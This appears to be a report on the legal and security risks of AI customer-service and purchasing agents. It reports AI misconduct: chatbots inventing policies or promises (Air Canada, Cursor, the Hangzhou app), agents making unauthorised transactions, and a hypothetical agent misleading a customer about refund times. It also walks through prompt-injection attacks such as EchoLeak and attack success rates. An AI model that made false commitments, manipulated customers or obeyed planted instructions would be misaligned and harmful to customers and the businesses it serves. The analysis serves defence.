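A finance executive charged with fraud used a consumer version of Claude on his own initiative to prepare his defence, and later gave the results to his lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in New York in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and the executive could not reasonably expect confidentiality because Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed it to train on the material and disclose it to others. Sending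 the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged. The judge also rejected work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation, because the lawyers had not directed the work, but he suggested that the analysis might differ if they had.

The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material. He treated it as work product, which usually stays protected unless a party discloses it to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. He reasoned that using ChatGPT did neither, because it is a tool, not a person.

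The rulings conflict less than they may seem to, because the Michigan plaintiff was doing work a lawyer would otherwise have done. Neither ruling binds other courts, and neither concerned a business account. Terms that bar training and restrict review should help a company argue that it kept the material confidential, but they don't turn a chat with an AI into a communication with a lawyer. A cautious company would have its legal department direct any use of a chatbot for a dispute, on a business account, and would tell managers that asking a chatbot about a dispute may create evidence.

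### What the data processing agreement must settle

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The law requires a binding contract between them, usually called a data processing agreement. The retailer is the controller, the agent vendor is a processor, and the model provider is normally a subprocessor.

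Which company is the processor can depend on where the model comes from. Anthropic says the cloud provider is the processor when a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, but Anthropic is the processor when the company uses it through Microsoft Foundry. Roles can also change with the purpose. If the agent vendor wants to study the retailer's cases to improve its own product, it probably becomes a controller for that use because it is choosing the purpose itself, so both companies need a legal basis for it. The provider's role is less clear for safety monitoring. OpenAI's addendum limits processing to delivering the service, while a published edition of its services agreement also allows it to use customer content to prevent abuse and enforce its policies. The retailer's lawyer should ask whether the provider does this as a processor or a controller.

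A processor needs the controller's authorisation to bring in subprocessors. Under OpenAI's addendum, the customer gives general authorisation in advance and has 30 days after notice of a change to object. If the customer and OpenAI can't resolve the objection, either may end the affected services. But the notice goes to the agent vendor, as OpenAI's customer. If the vendor forwards it after three weeks, the retailer has about nine days left. The retailer's contract should set a deadline for passing on notices and specify whether the retailer may leave the vendor without penalty if its objection fails.

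A vendor may store data in one country and process it in another. OpenAI can store API data in the United Kingdom but does not offer to run the model there, so a UK retailer's orders may still leave the country each time the model processes them. In the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland, it offers both storage and processing for supported models and functions. Neither option covers account data, usage data, or anything a connector sends to another company. When personal data leaves the EEA, the GDPR requires a legal mechanism for the transfer, such as the European Commission's standard contractual clauses.

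OpenAI agrees to return or delete customer data on instruction when the contract ends, except any the law requires it to keep. The retailer needs the same commitment from its agent vendor, with a deadline and explicit coverage of logs, backups and memory notes. It also needs the vendor's help with erasure requests during the contract. OpenAI's addendum makes the customer responsible for configuring retention lawfully, so if the vendor leaves a default setting on, the retailer can't assume OpenAI will correct it.

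The agreement must also describe the data. Under OpenAI's schedule, no sensitive data is intended, apart from what users unexpectedly include in free text. Customers often include such details. Someone returning a kettle may explain that her arthritis makes it too heavy to lift, and the agent will send that to the provider with the rest of her message. The retailer should therefore plan for health data, even though its refund form has no questions about health. The liability clauses cover how much the vendor would pay if such data leaked.

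## When an agent's promise binds the company

The invoice agent described earlier could renew the document-signing subscription without breaking any payment rule. OpenAI still places the renewal outside the agent's task, because signing a contract has legal consequences. Unlike an ordinary invoice, which records a debt the company already owes, a renewal creates a new debt, perhaps for three years, on whatever terms the supplier now uses.

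Permission to make a payment is different from authority to commit, which is the power to take on obligations in the company's name. The payment system caps the refund agent's refunds at $200, but the agent can promise more in an email.

Suppose a customer asks a retailer's agent whether she could return a $180 coffee machine after Christmas. The retailer accepts returns within 30 days, but the agent tells her she has 90. She buys the machine and sends it back on day 60. She may have a claim under legal doctrines much older than AI, even though nobody at the retailer decided to give her 90 days.

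### How a company can be bound without deciding to be

In law, an agent is a person or firm that acts for another, called the principal, under the principal's control and with the consent of both. The law firm FKKS applies the main doctrines to AI agents, drawing on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US case law that courts often follow.

Actual authority exists when the principal has let the agent know that it may act. It can be express, as in a system prompt or a permission setting, or implied, for instance when the company has repeatedly let the agent do something without objecting. The retailer's system prompt contains the 30-day policy, so the agent had no express authority to offer 90 days. But if staff have honoured its extensions for months, a customer could argue that it had implied authority.

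An agent has apparent authority to bind a company when the company's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent has that authority. The agent can't create this authority just by claiming to have it. A customer who wants to hold a retailer to its agent's promise has to point to something the retailer did, such as placing the agent behind a button labelled "Questions about returns? Ask here."

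Ratification means approving an unauthorised act afterwards, which a company can do by knowingly keeping the benefit. If the company discovers the subscription renewal in November and keeps using the service to sign documents all winter, it will struggle to argue in spring that it never agreed.

Under negligent misrepresentation, a company is liable for a careless false statement if someone reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The claim doesn't require a contract or any authority to make one, so the customer with the coffee machine could use it even if a court decided that the agent had no power to change the returns policy.

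### Is the agent a tool or a representative?

The simplest way to attribute the agent's email to the retailer is to treat the software as the retailer's tool. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?* (Helms, Krieser and Wolf, 2024) cites the Restatement, which treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it. When the software goes wrong, even in a way nobody anticipated, its user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty tool.

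The Restatement's illustration is a dog whose owner has trained it to fetch beer. The dog carries a pack to the shop, and the shopkeeper fills it and bills the owner. When the dog later starts making trips without being sent, the owner still has to pay for the beer, because the shopkeeper had no notice that these trips were different.

Legislation supports this approach up to a point. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, and the law firm Baker McKenzie thinks the federal definition of an electronic agent covers modern AI. But the federal rule applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and it leaves courts to decide when that is so. The retailer therefore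 can't avoid a contract merely because no employee read the email, but the customer still has to show that the promise of 90 days is legally attributable to the retailer.

Courts have attributed the output of much simpler programs to the companies that used them. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes a US case in which State Farm, an insurer, had to honour a policy renewal its computer had made. The court reasoned that a computer only follows the information and directions its programmers supply, so the mistake was human. That reasoning doesn't fit a language model very well, since nobody at the retailer wrote a rule that produces "90 days". The dog is a better comparison because it also did something its owner hadn't trained it to do. But the dog's owner had an existing arrangement with the shopkeeper. A new customer has no such history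 with the retailer, so her case depends much more on how the website presents the agent.

A court could also treat the AI agent like a sales clerk and apply the rules on apparent authority. Helms and colleagues use apparent authority only as an analogy, because they accept that software can't legally be an agent. It isn't a person, it can't consent to anything, and the Restatement excludes inanimate objects.

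The objection is right about the definition, but it probably doesn't help the retailer much. Consent matters mainly in disputes between a principal and its agent. The customer's claim depends on what the retailer did and what she reasonably believed, and she can prove both without showing that the software has any legal status. That status affects whom else she can sue. A human clerk who exceeds their authority may be personally liable, but software has no money, so the claim falls on the retailer, which may try to recover from its vendor.

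Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that courts should simply apply apparent authority to customer-service chatbots. The business chooses the chatbot and sets its limits, while a customer can't tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. The argument is persuasive for an answer about returns, which customers expect a service clerk to know, but less so for a promise that no clerk would make.

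In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, acted as an agent of the employers using it. FKKS describes the reasoning as being about Workday's tools, but the defendant is Workday itself, a company that can be an agent in the ordinary way, so the case doesn't resolve the objection.

### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decided

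The best-known decision on a chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

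Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this implied the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", a phrase later accounts often attribute to the airline, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, so he didn't need a theory of AI agents to decide the case.

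Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. Air Canada owed him that duty because he was its customer. On whether his reliance was reasonable, the airline couldn't explain why a customer should trust one part of its website more than another, or why a customer should check one part against another.

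The reasoning on negligence is the least developed part of the decision. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal said little about what reasonable care would have involved. Barry Sookman criticises the decision for this. A company that could show how it tested its chatbot, monitored its answers and corrected mistakes would have a better defence. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff without giving the tribunal a copy, so the decision doesn't establish whether a well-written term would have protected the airline.

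The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The damages were compensation for a careless statement, meant to restore the position Moffatt would have been in without it. Helms and colleagues write that the tribunal "enforced the chatbot's promise", which is not strictly accurate, although the sum does look like the promised discount.

In the coffee machine example, this difference could be worth $180. If the 90 days are part of the contract, the customer returns the machine and gets her money back. If she has only a claim for misrepresentation, the usual measure of damages in *Moffatt* is the price she paid for the machine minus its market value at the time of sale. The machine was presumably worth about $180, so she might recover nothing, although some courts could undo the sale instead.

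*Moffatt* does not bind other courts. Neither side had a lawyer; Moffatt represented himself, and an employee represented the airline. The reasoning is ordinary enough that other courts may well agree with it, but the decision is not settled law on AI agents.

### Rulings since *Moffatt*

A Chinese court reached the opposite result, finding an AI provider not liable for its app's promise. According to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*, in June 2025 a user asked a general AI app about university admissions and got an incorrect campus address. When he challenged it, the app insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* reports that he sued for 9,999 yuan.

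The court dismissed the claim. According to the news site Sixth Tone, two of its reasons were that an AI lacks the legal status to make a binding declaration and that the developer hadn't authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. The court also found that the provider had taken reasonable care, partly because it reminded users that answers might be inaccurate. Song and Wang date the ruling to December 2025, while Mondaq's article dates it to January 2026. Neither side appealed.

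The Hangzhou decision offers the retailer little reassurance. The defendant ran an app that answers questions about almost anything, and paying people for wrong addresses was not part of its business, whereas the refund agent exists to tell customers what the retailer will do about their orders. The two decisions are also closer on carelessness than their results suggest, because the test in both was whether the company had taken reasonable care.

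In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable because its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the defence that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. Heaton concludes that a business is responsible for whatever its chatbot tells customers. The ruling supports this for false statements, but the case concerned harm to third parties, and nobody was trying to enforce a promise.

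A California statute in force since January 2026 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that other defences remain available, including those about causation and foreseeability. *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, by Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, found no reported case in South Africa on a chatbot's statements.

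None of these rulings enforces a chatbot's promise as a contract, so the retailer's lawyer still has to reason from older cases about machines, clerks and mistakes.

### Offers the customer should have doubted

In 2023 a customer got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he proposed, then got it to agree to sell him a Tahoe SUV for one dollar. Helms and colleagues see almost no chance that a court would enforce this agreement, because he acted in bad faith and no reasonable buyer would think the dealer meant it. If he had offered the full sticker price, they think a court might enforce it, depending largely on whether the dealer had presented the chatbot as a way to buy a car.

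A small UK shop had a somewhat harder case in 2026, though the only evidence is a Reddit post that Hinojosa recounts. A customer spent about an hour persuading the shop's AI assistant to create a discount and keep raising it, until the assistant produced a code for 80% off. When the checkout rejected the code, the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit.

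The owner seems to have had fairly good grounds for refusing to honor the deal. The customer had bargained for an hour, which suggests they knew this wasn't a normal offer, and the failed code was a further warning. Returning the deposit also made it harder to argue that the owner had accepted the deal by keeping the money. But if the assistant had offered 20% off a kettle without prompting, and the customer had bought it for that reason, the owner would have found it much harder to justify refusing the discount.

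A chatbot can also invent a rule that works against customers. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, told a developer that each subscription now covered only one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that no such policy existed and that co-founder Michael Truell corrected it on Reddit. A support reply is unlikely to change a contract that customers already have. But a customer who bought a second subscription because of the reply could have claimed the cost as a loss caused by a careless misstatement.

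If the agent wrongly tells the kettle's owner that she can't have a refund, the retailer might never notice. The payment system has no transaction to block, and she may give up without complaining, so the complaint rate may stay low.

A company might not be bound by a price so wrong that the customer must have noticed. The doctrine of unilateral mistake can make a contract void if one side was mistaken about an important term and the other side knew it. If the agent quotes the $180 coffee machine at $1.80, a customer who realises that the decimal point is in the wrong place can't hold the retailer to the price. Courts usually have to infer what the customer knew from the circumstances, and they treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge.

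The doctrine is harder to apply when software acts on both sides, as in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update a program that fetched outside prices, and the exchange ran short of orders. Its system then forced two traders to buy the cryptocurrency ether at the best price available. B2C2's trading software sold it to them at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set that figure as a fallback so that the software would always have a price to use. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

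No person at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore looked at the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he wasn't trying to exploit a mistake, and the contracts stood.

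This method may not work for a language model. If a customer's shopping agent buys the coffee machine for $1.80, the agent's developers probably never thought about coffee machines, so their state of mind won't reveal much about the purchase. The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, so a court would have to find another test. It might ask what the customer knew when she instructed her agent, or what a reasonable person would have concluded from the price.

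*Quoine* also separates a mistake about a contract's terms from a mistake about the surrounding facts. The judgment discusses an English case, *Statoil v. Louis Dreyfus*, in which an employee settled a shipping claim after getting the date of unloading wrong by 11 days. The other side noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement was still binding because the date wasn't one of its terms.

The refund agent could easily do the same. Suppose it misreads a delivery date, concludes that a parcel came three weeks late, and offers the customer $40 to settle her complaint, which she accepts. The agent offered the amount it intended, but for a bad reason. Under the reasoning in *Statoil*, the retailer would probably have to pay even if she had spotted the error, provided she hadn't misled the agent. The doctrine of mistake therefore protects the retailer against an absurd price but does little about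 a plausible offer based on a wrong fact, which is probably the more common error.

### When a disclaimer helps

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is the usual precaution, but it doesn't tell the customer which answers to doubt. If she asks how long she has to return a coffee machine and gets a clear answer from the retailer's own service channel, she still has good reason to rely on it. The refund agent works inside the customer's account, invites important questions and answers without qualification, and Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* observes that a general warning counts for less under those conditions.

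A notice about authority is more useful. The retailer could write next to the message box: "This assistant can't change our returns policy or approve a refund above $200. A member of staff will confirm any exception by email." A customer who has read this can hardly claim she reasonably believed the agent could approve a $600 refund. Helms and colleagues also suggest an express notice that the chatbot can't bind the company. They suggest having customers acknowledge a warning about false answers before the chat begins, too, but admit that such warnings could defeat the purpose of using a chatbot.

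Even a specific notice may fail if the retailer doesn't follow it in practice. If the agent regularly announces exceptions and staff honour them, customers will reasonably believe the practice over the notice. Consumer law may also limit the notice's effect. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a term may be unfair if it limits a seller's obligation to respect commitments made by its agents. It is unclear whether software counts as an agent for that purpose, so a European retailer can't be sure that the notice will protect it.

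Disclaimers about the agent's answers also don't cover what customers tell it. Mondaq's article points out that a message such as "I dispute this transaction" or "I revoke authorization" can start a legal process even if the chatbot's reply contains no error. Under a US rule on electronic transfers, for example, a bank may have to investigate after a customer sends a qualifying notice. Whether a chat message qualifies depends on the rule and the bank's procedures. The retailer should decide in advance which messages, such as cancellations and legal complaints, go straight to a person.

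### When the agent accepts another party's terms

An agent can also commit the company by clicking "accept". Patel (2026) argues in *Contracting By Agent* that courts can ask whether the company's earlier instructions and the agent's later actions together amount to agreement to particular terms, without deciding whether an AI can form a contract. The answer may depend on which terms applied, which act counted as acceptance, when it took place, and how much choice the agent had.

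Suppose an employee set up the invoice agent in March, and in October the agent renewed the signing service. Since the last renewal, the supplier had changed the term from one year to three and lowered the limit on its own liability, and nobody at the company saw the new terms. The supplier will argue that the renewal came from a valid account, that the payment cleared, and that the company didn't complain when the same account was used to renew last year. The last fact is the most damaging because it is the company's own conduct and could support apparent authority.

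The company could reply that it authorised the agent only to pay invoices, and that nobody had a real chance to read the terms. Patel thinks the second point is stronger here than in ordinary online shopping, where courts usually assume that the buyer could have read the page. He still expects courts to be reluctant to strike out standard terms. Courts may be even less sympathetic to a business that chose to let software accept terms for it than to a consumer. In *Quoine*, the majority noted that the parties had chosen automated trading without reserving a right to review the contracts, and it refused to give them one afterwards.

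The retailer will face the same problem in reverse when customers use their own shopping agents. If an agent ticks the box to accept the retailer's terms, the customer may later argue that she never saw or agreed to them. FKKS considers these questions unsettled.

Patel advises companies to decide which event counts as acceptance, save the exact terms in force at that moment, and record separately what the user instructed, what the system inferred and what the agent accepted. These records would help the company show what the invoice agent agreed to, but they wouldn't undo the renewal. Once the company discovers the renewal, it should object promptly and, if practical, stop using the service, so that continued use doesn't count as ratifying the contract.

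The refund agent should rarely need to accept anyone's terms. But if it files a claim for the cracked kettle on the parcel carrier's website, the form may include a box accepting $20 in full settlement. A tool that submits only the order number and a photograph, and stops if the form has any other field, would keep the agent from accepting the settlement.

### Limits that work on the refund agent

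If the agent writes "we'll refund you $600", the payment system will block the payment, but the customer will still have the email. The retailer can reduce this risk with a process in which the model never has to type an amount. The agent requests the refund first, the payment system approves or refuses it, and the harness inserts the approved amount into a standard confirmation. Discounts can work the same way, with a code that the shop's system creates under its own maximum.

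Fixed wording does something similar for policies. The retailer's lawyer writes short passages on returns, delivery and warranties, and the model chooses one for the harness to insert unchanged. This would stop the agent from inventing a 90-day return period in that passage, but the agent could still choose the wrong passage or apply the right one incorrectly. Ordinary software should therefore work out anything that follows from a rule. For the coffee machine, it would add 30 days to the delivery date and insert the last day for returns.

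Most customers will also want a reply to what they wrote, so the agent needs some free text. The harness can hold any message in which the free text contains an amount, a deadline or a word such as "guarantee". This will miss some promises, such as "You'll have plenty of time after Christmas", which could still persuade someone to buy. A second model might catch these, but OpenAI classes review by a model as advisory and warns against relying on it alone where an effect must not occur automatically.

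A person should approve new commitments before the agent communicates them. For this retailer, these would include exceptions to policy, offers to settle a legal claim, and acceptance of another company's terms. If 2% of the 20,000 monthly cases needed approval, one employee could probably handle the resulting 400 a month, or about 13 a day, along with other work. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect and where it will go. Here, she should see the exact sentence the customer will receive, the cost if the retailer has to honour it, and the policy it departs from, although this doesn't ensure that she reads it carefully.

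Some wrong promises will still reach customers. For small amounts, honouring the promise will usually cost less than arguing about it, and the retailer can say in writing that it is making an exception. It should also search its records for the same mistake in other emails, because the agent was answering other customers with the same configuration.

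## Manipulation of the agent and by the agent

So far the refund agent has overpaid or overpromised by mistake, but someone can also deliberately cause it to do so. Suppose the customer's photograph of the cracked kettle includes a line of text instructing the agent to refund a different order, and the agent does. This is called prompt injection. The agent treats text in material it reads as an instruction, even though whoever wrote the text had no authority to instruct it. Here that authority belongs to the retailer, which can tell the agent which orders qualify for a refund.

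A customer can also persuade the agent to give her too much money. For example, she writes that the kettle was a wedding present and that the shop has let her down twice before, and the agent gives her $200 for a $48 kettle. The agent correctly treated her message as a customer's request but judged the request badly. The persuader may also be software, such as another company's purchasing agent.

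An agent manipulates a person when it gets them to decide something by making false statements, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving reasons they could check. For example, an agent manipulates a customer returning a kettle if it tells her that a refund takes six weeks but store credit arrives today, when both take a day.

A company needs different protections against planted instructions, emotional appeals to the agent, and manipulation by the agent. A filter that looks for planted instructions won't catch a customer's sad story about a wedding present, and a cap on refunds won't stop the agent from talking a customer out of money she is owed.

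### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Security teams often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that the comparison is dangerous.

SQL injection has a dependable remedy. The developer sends the command and the customer's entry to the database separately, and the database never executes the entry. This works because a database handles commands and data differently. Developers adopted the remedy widely after a decade of breaches, and the flaw is now rare.

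A language model has no such separation. It receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's words as one text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The harness can mark where the customer's message begins and ends, but the marks are part of the same text. Training can make the model follow them more often, but can't guarantee that it always will.

David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A check on the customer's account solves the ordinary confused deputy problem, but new text can always confuse a language model in a new way. A company can make that confusion less likely and less damaging, but can't remove the flaw. He suggests that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

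### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-known flaw of this kind in an office product is EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites it as a case in which an injection could extract data without any user interaction.

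An outsider could carry out the attack by emailing an employee, who didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When she later asked Copilot about her work, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the outsider's instructions, and send internal information to a server outside the company. The researchers who demonstrated the attack got past a Microsoft filter meant to catch such emails. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

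Nobody had stolen a password, and Copilot opened only what the employee herself could open. Teaching staff not to click on suspicious links would not have helped. Copilot could read both private data and messages from strangers, and its answers could cause information to leave the company. A buyer might still have thought it fairly safe, because its job here was to answer questions and not to move money.

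Microsoft fixed this particular vulnerability. To guard against others, a company could keep outside email away from an assistant that also searches confidential files, or block connections from the assistant's output to outside addresses. The first precaution would make the assistant less useful to the many employees who want it mainly for help with outside email.

### How often attacks succeed

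Model providers publish their own measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, is unusually detailed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September. Both include a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing. The benchmark grew out of a public competition. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and no model withstood them all. Contestants also had to hide their attacks from the agent's user. The research paper on the competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as from British and American government institutes, so it isn't fully independent of the companies whose models it tests.

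| Model and setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded, no added safeguards | With safeguards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%; 4 of 40 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer screen | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts; 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25%; 1 of 14 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, web browser | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios | 0%; 0 of 129 | Anthropic |
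| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 and 15 | 0.2% at 1; 2.0% within 15 | Not reported | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not reported | 8.5% within 15 | OpenAI |

An average success rate can hide a weakness in a single scenario. In the computer-screen test, attackers succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of those successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. A buyer should therefore ask how many scenarios failed and which ones, because one of them may resemble its own use.

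Anthropic and OpenAI used different editions of the benchmark, with 1,130 and 1,810 attacks, so the 2.0% and 8.5% don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

Gray Swan now publishes its own comparisons. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic's models did almost as well. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model whose weights anyone can download, attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan says it funds these public tests itself, though it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia. An agent vendor that switches to a cheaper open model could greatly increase the retailer's risk.

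Paying for a more capable model doesn't necessarily help either. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts, compared with 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks hidden in outside content, while OpenAI reports 99.79% for Astra, a model from the same family. The retailer needs the figures for the exact model it will use.

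Models have become much better at resisting manipulation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attackers got through to that November 2025 model 33.6% of the time with ten strong attacks and 63% of the time with a hundred. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat cites a 78.6% chance that an attacker would succeed within 200 attempts on a graphical interface, or 57.1% with safeguards. The same model withstood every attack in a coding test, so a good result in one setting doesn't guarantee a good result in another.

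The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the zero in the table. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero failures in 129 would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 2%. The result also depends on safeguards that Anthropic runs in its own products. A vendor that builds its own harness around the model may not have them, so the retailer should ask whether it does.

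### What a low rate means when attempts are unlimited

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 0.2%, this is 3% for 15 attempts, 50% for about 350, and 86% for 1,000.

If 5% of the refund agent's 20,000 monthly cases contained an attack, the agent would face 1,000 attempts a month. At a success rate of 0.2%, the retailer should expect at least one successful attack in most months. A model ten times as robust would reduce the monthly chance of at least one success to about 18%, but the chance over a year would still be about 91%.

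Real attempts aren't independent. At a success rate of 0.56% per attempt, the formula predicts that the attacker in the coding test would break about two thirds of the scenarios within 200 attempts, but the attacker broke only a third. Most scenarios withstood every attempt, and the weak ones failed repeatedly. This is partly good news for the retailer, but once someone finds a weak spot, the next attempt there is much more likely to work. Anthropic points out that a single text planted on a public page can affect every agent that reads it.

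None of these figures measures the probability of a breach in practice, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes the same point about OpenAI's. Anthropic let its attackers practise on the test scenarios, and notes that real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection with each attempt. These obstacles protect the refund agent less than an internal agent, because anyone can write to the refund agent and see how it replies.

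Detecting attacks is therefore worth some effort. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and he recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. At the retailer, a request to refund someone else's order should produce an alert as well as a refusal. A dozen refusals in one customer's cases within an hour would be a good reason to have a person review them.

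### What each defence guarantees

Model providers train their models to ignore planted instructions. This makes attacks succeed less often, but it doesn't guarantee protection against attacks the training didn't cover, and training on more attacks can give a worse result. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained one copy of it on the 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on the 4,282 from the other. In a test on 40 known weak spots, the worst of three new attacks succeeded on 19 in the copy trained on the larger set and 11 in the copy trained on the smaller set.

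The test was small, but the pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the more productive tool had mostly reworded a few tricks. A vendor that claims to have tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks should be able to say how many different techniques those attacks used.

Filters examine incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it. They also make attacks less likely to succeed but can't guarantee to stop them, and David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. Filters can also make an agent less useful. Under one attack in the same study, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more than the researchers' own method, but the agent behind it finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks, because the filter discarded each suspicious document whole, including the information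 the agent needed. If the retailer's filter did this to customer emails, the agent would be safe from many attacks but would fail to refund many customers for their kettles.

Some defenses interfere less with ordinary tasks. The researchers trained their own agents to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. One of these agents finished 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before the training. Persistent attackers still exploited up to 10% of the weak spots after about 250 tries.

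A company can also instruct the agent to ask for approval before consequential actions. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces designed to induce mistakes through ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. With the instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. The tests did not focus specifically on injection attacks.

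The defences that offer a guarantee work outside the model. OpenAI's guide says that untrusted content must not be able to authorise a consequential action by itself. David C reports a rule from a discussion between two developers that an agent that reads someone's text should keep only the privileges that person also has.

For each action the refund agent could take, the retailer can ask whether it would give the customer a button for that action on its website. It would let her request a refund on her own recent order, so it's acceptable for her message to lead to one. It would never let her change another customer's address, so the agent shouldn't be able to do that while handling her case. The task tokens described earlier can enforce this limit.

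The retailer can go further and split the work. One model, with no tools, reads the customer's message and fills in a form with an order number, a complaint type from a fixed list, and the amount requested. Ordinary code checks the form against the order and the refund policy, and issues or refuses the refund. A planted instruction may still corrupt the form, for example by making the model report damage to an intact kettle, but it can't trigger an action that the form doesn't provide for.

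Microsoft has developed a larger version of this idea called FIDES, which uses information flow control to block injections by fixed rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Information flow control labels data by its origin and refuses an action if untrusted data has influenced it in a way the policy forbids. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes another larger version, CaMeL, built at Google and ETH Zurich. CaMeL fixes the plan of action from the user's request before it reads any untrusted content. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with its guarantees in place, against 84% for a system without the defence.

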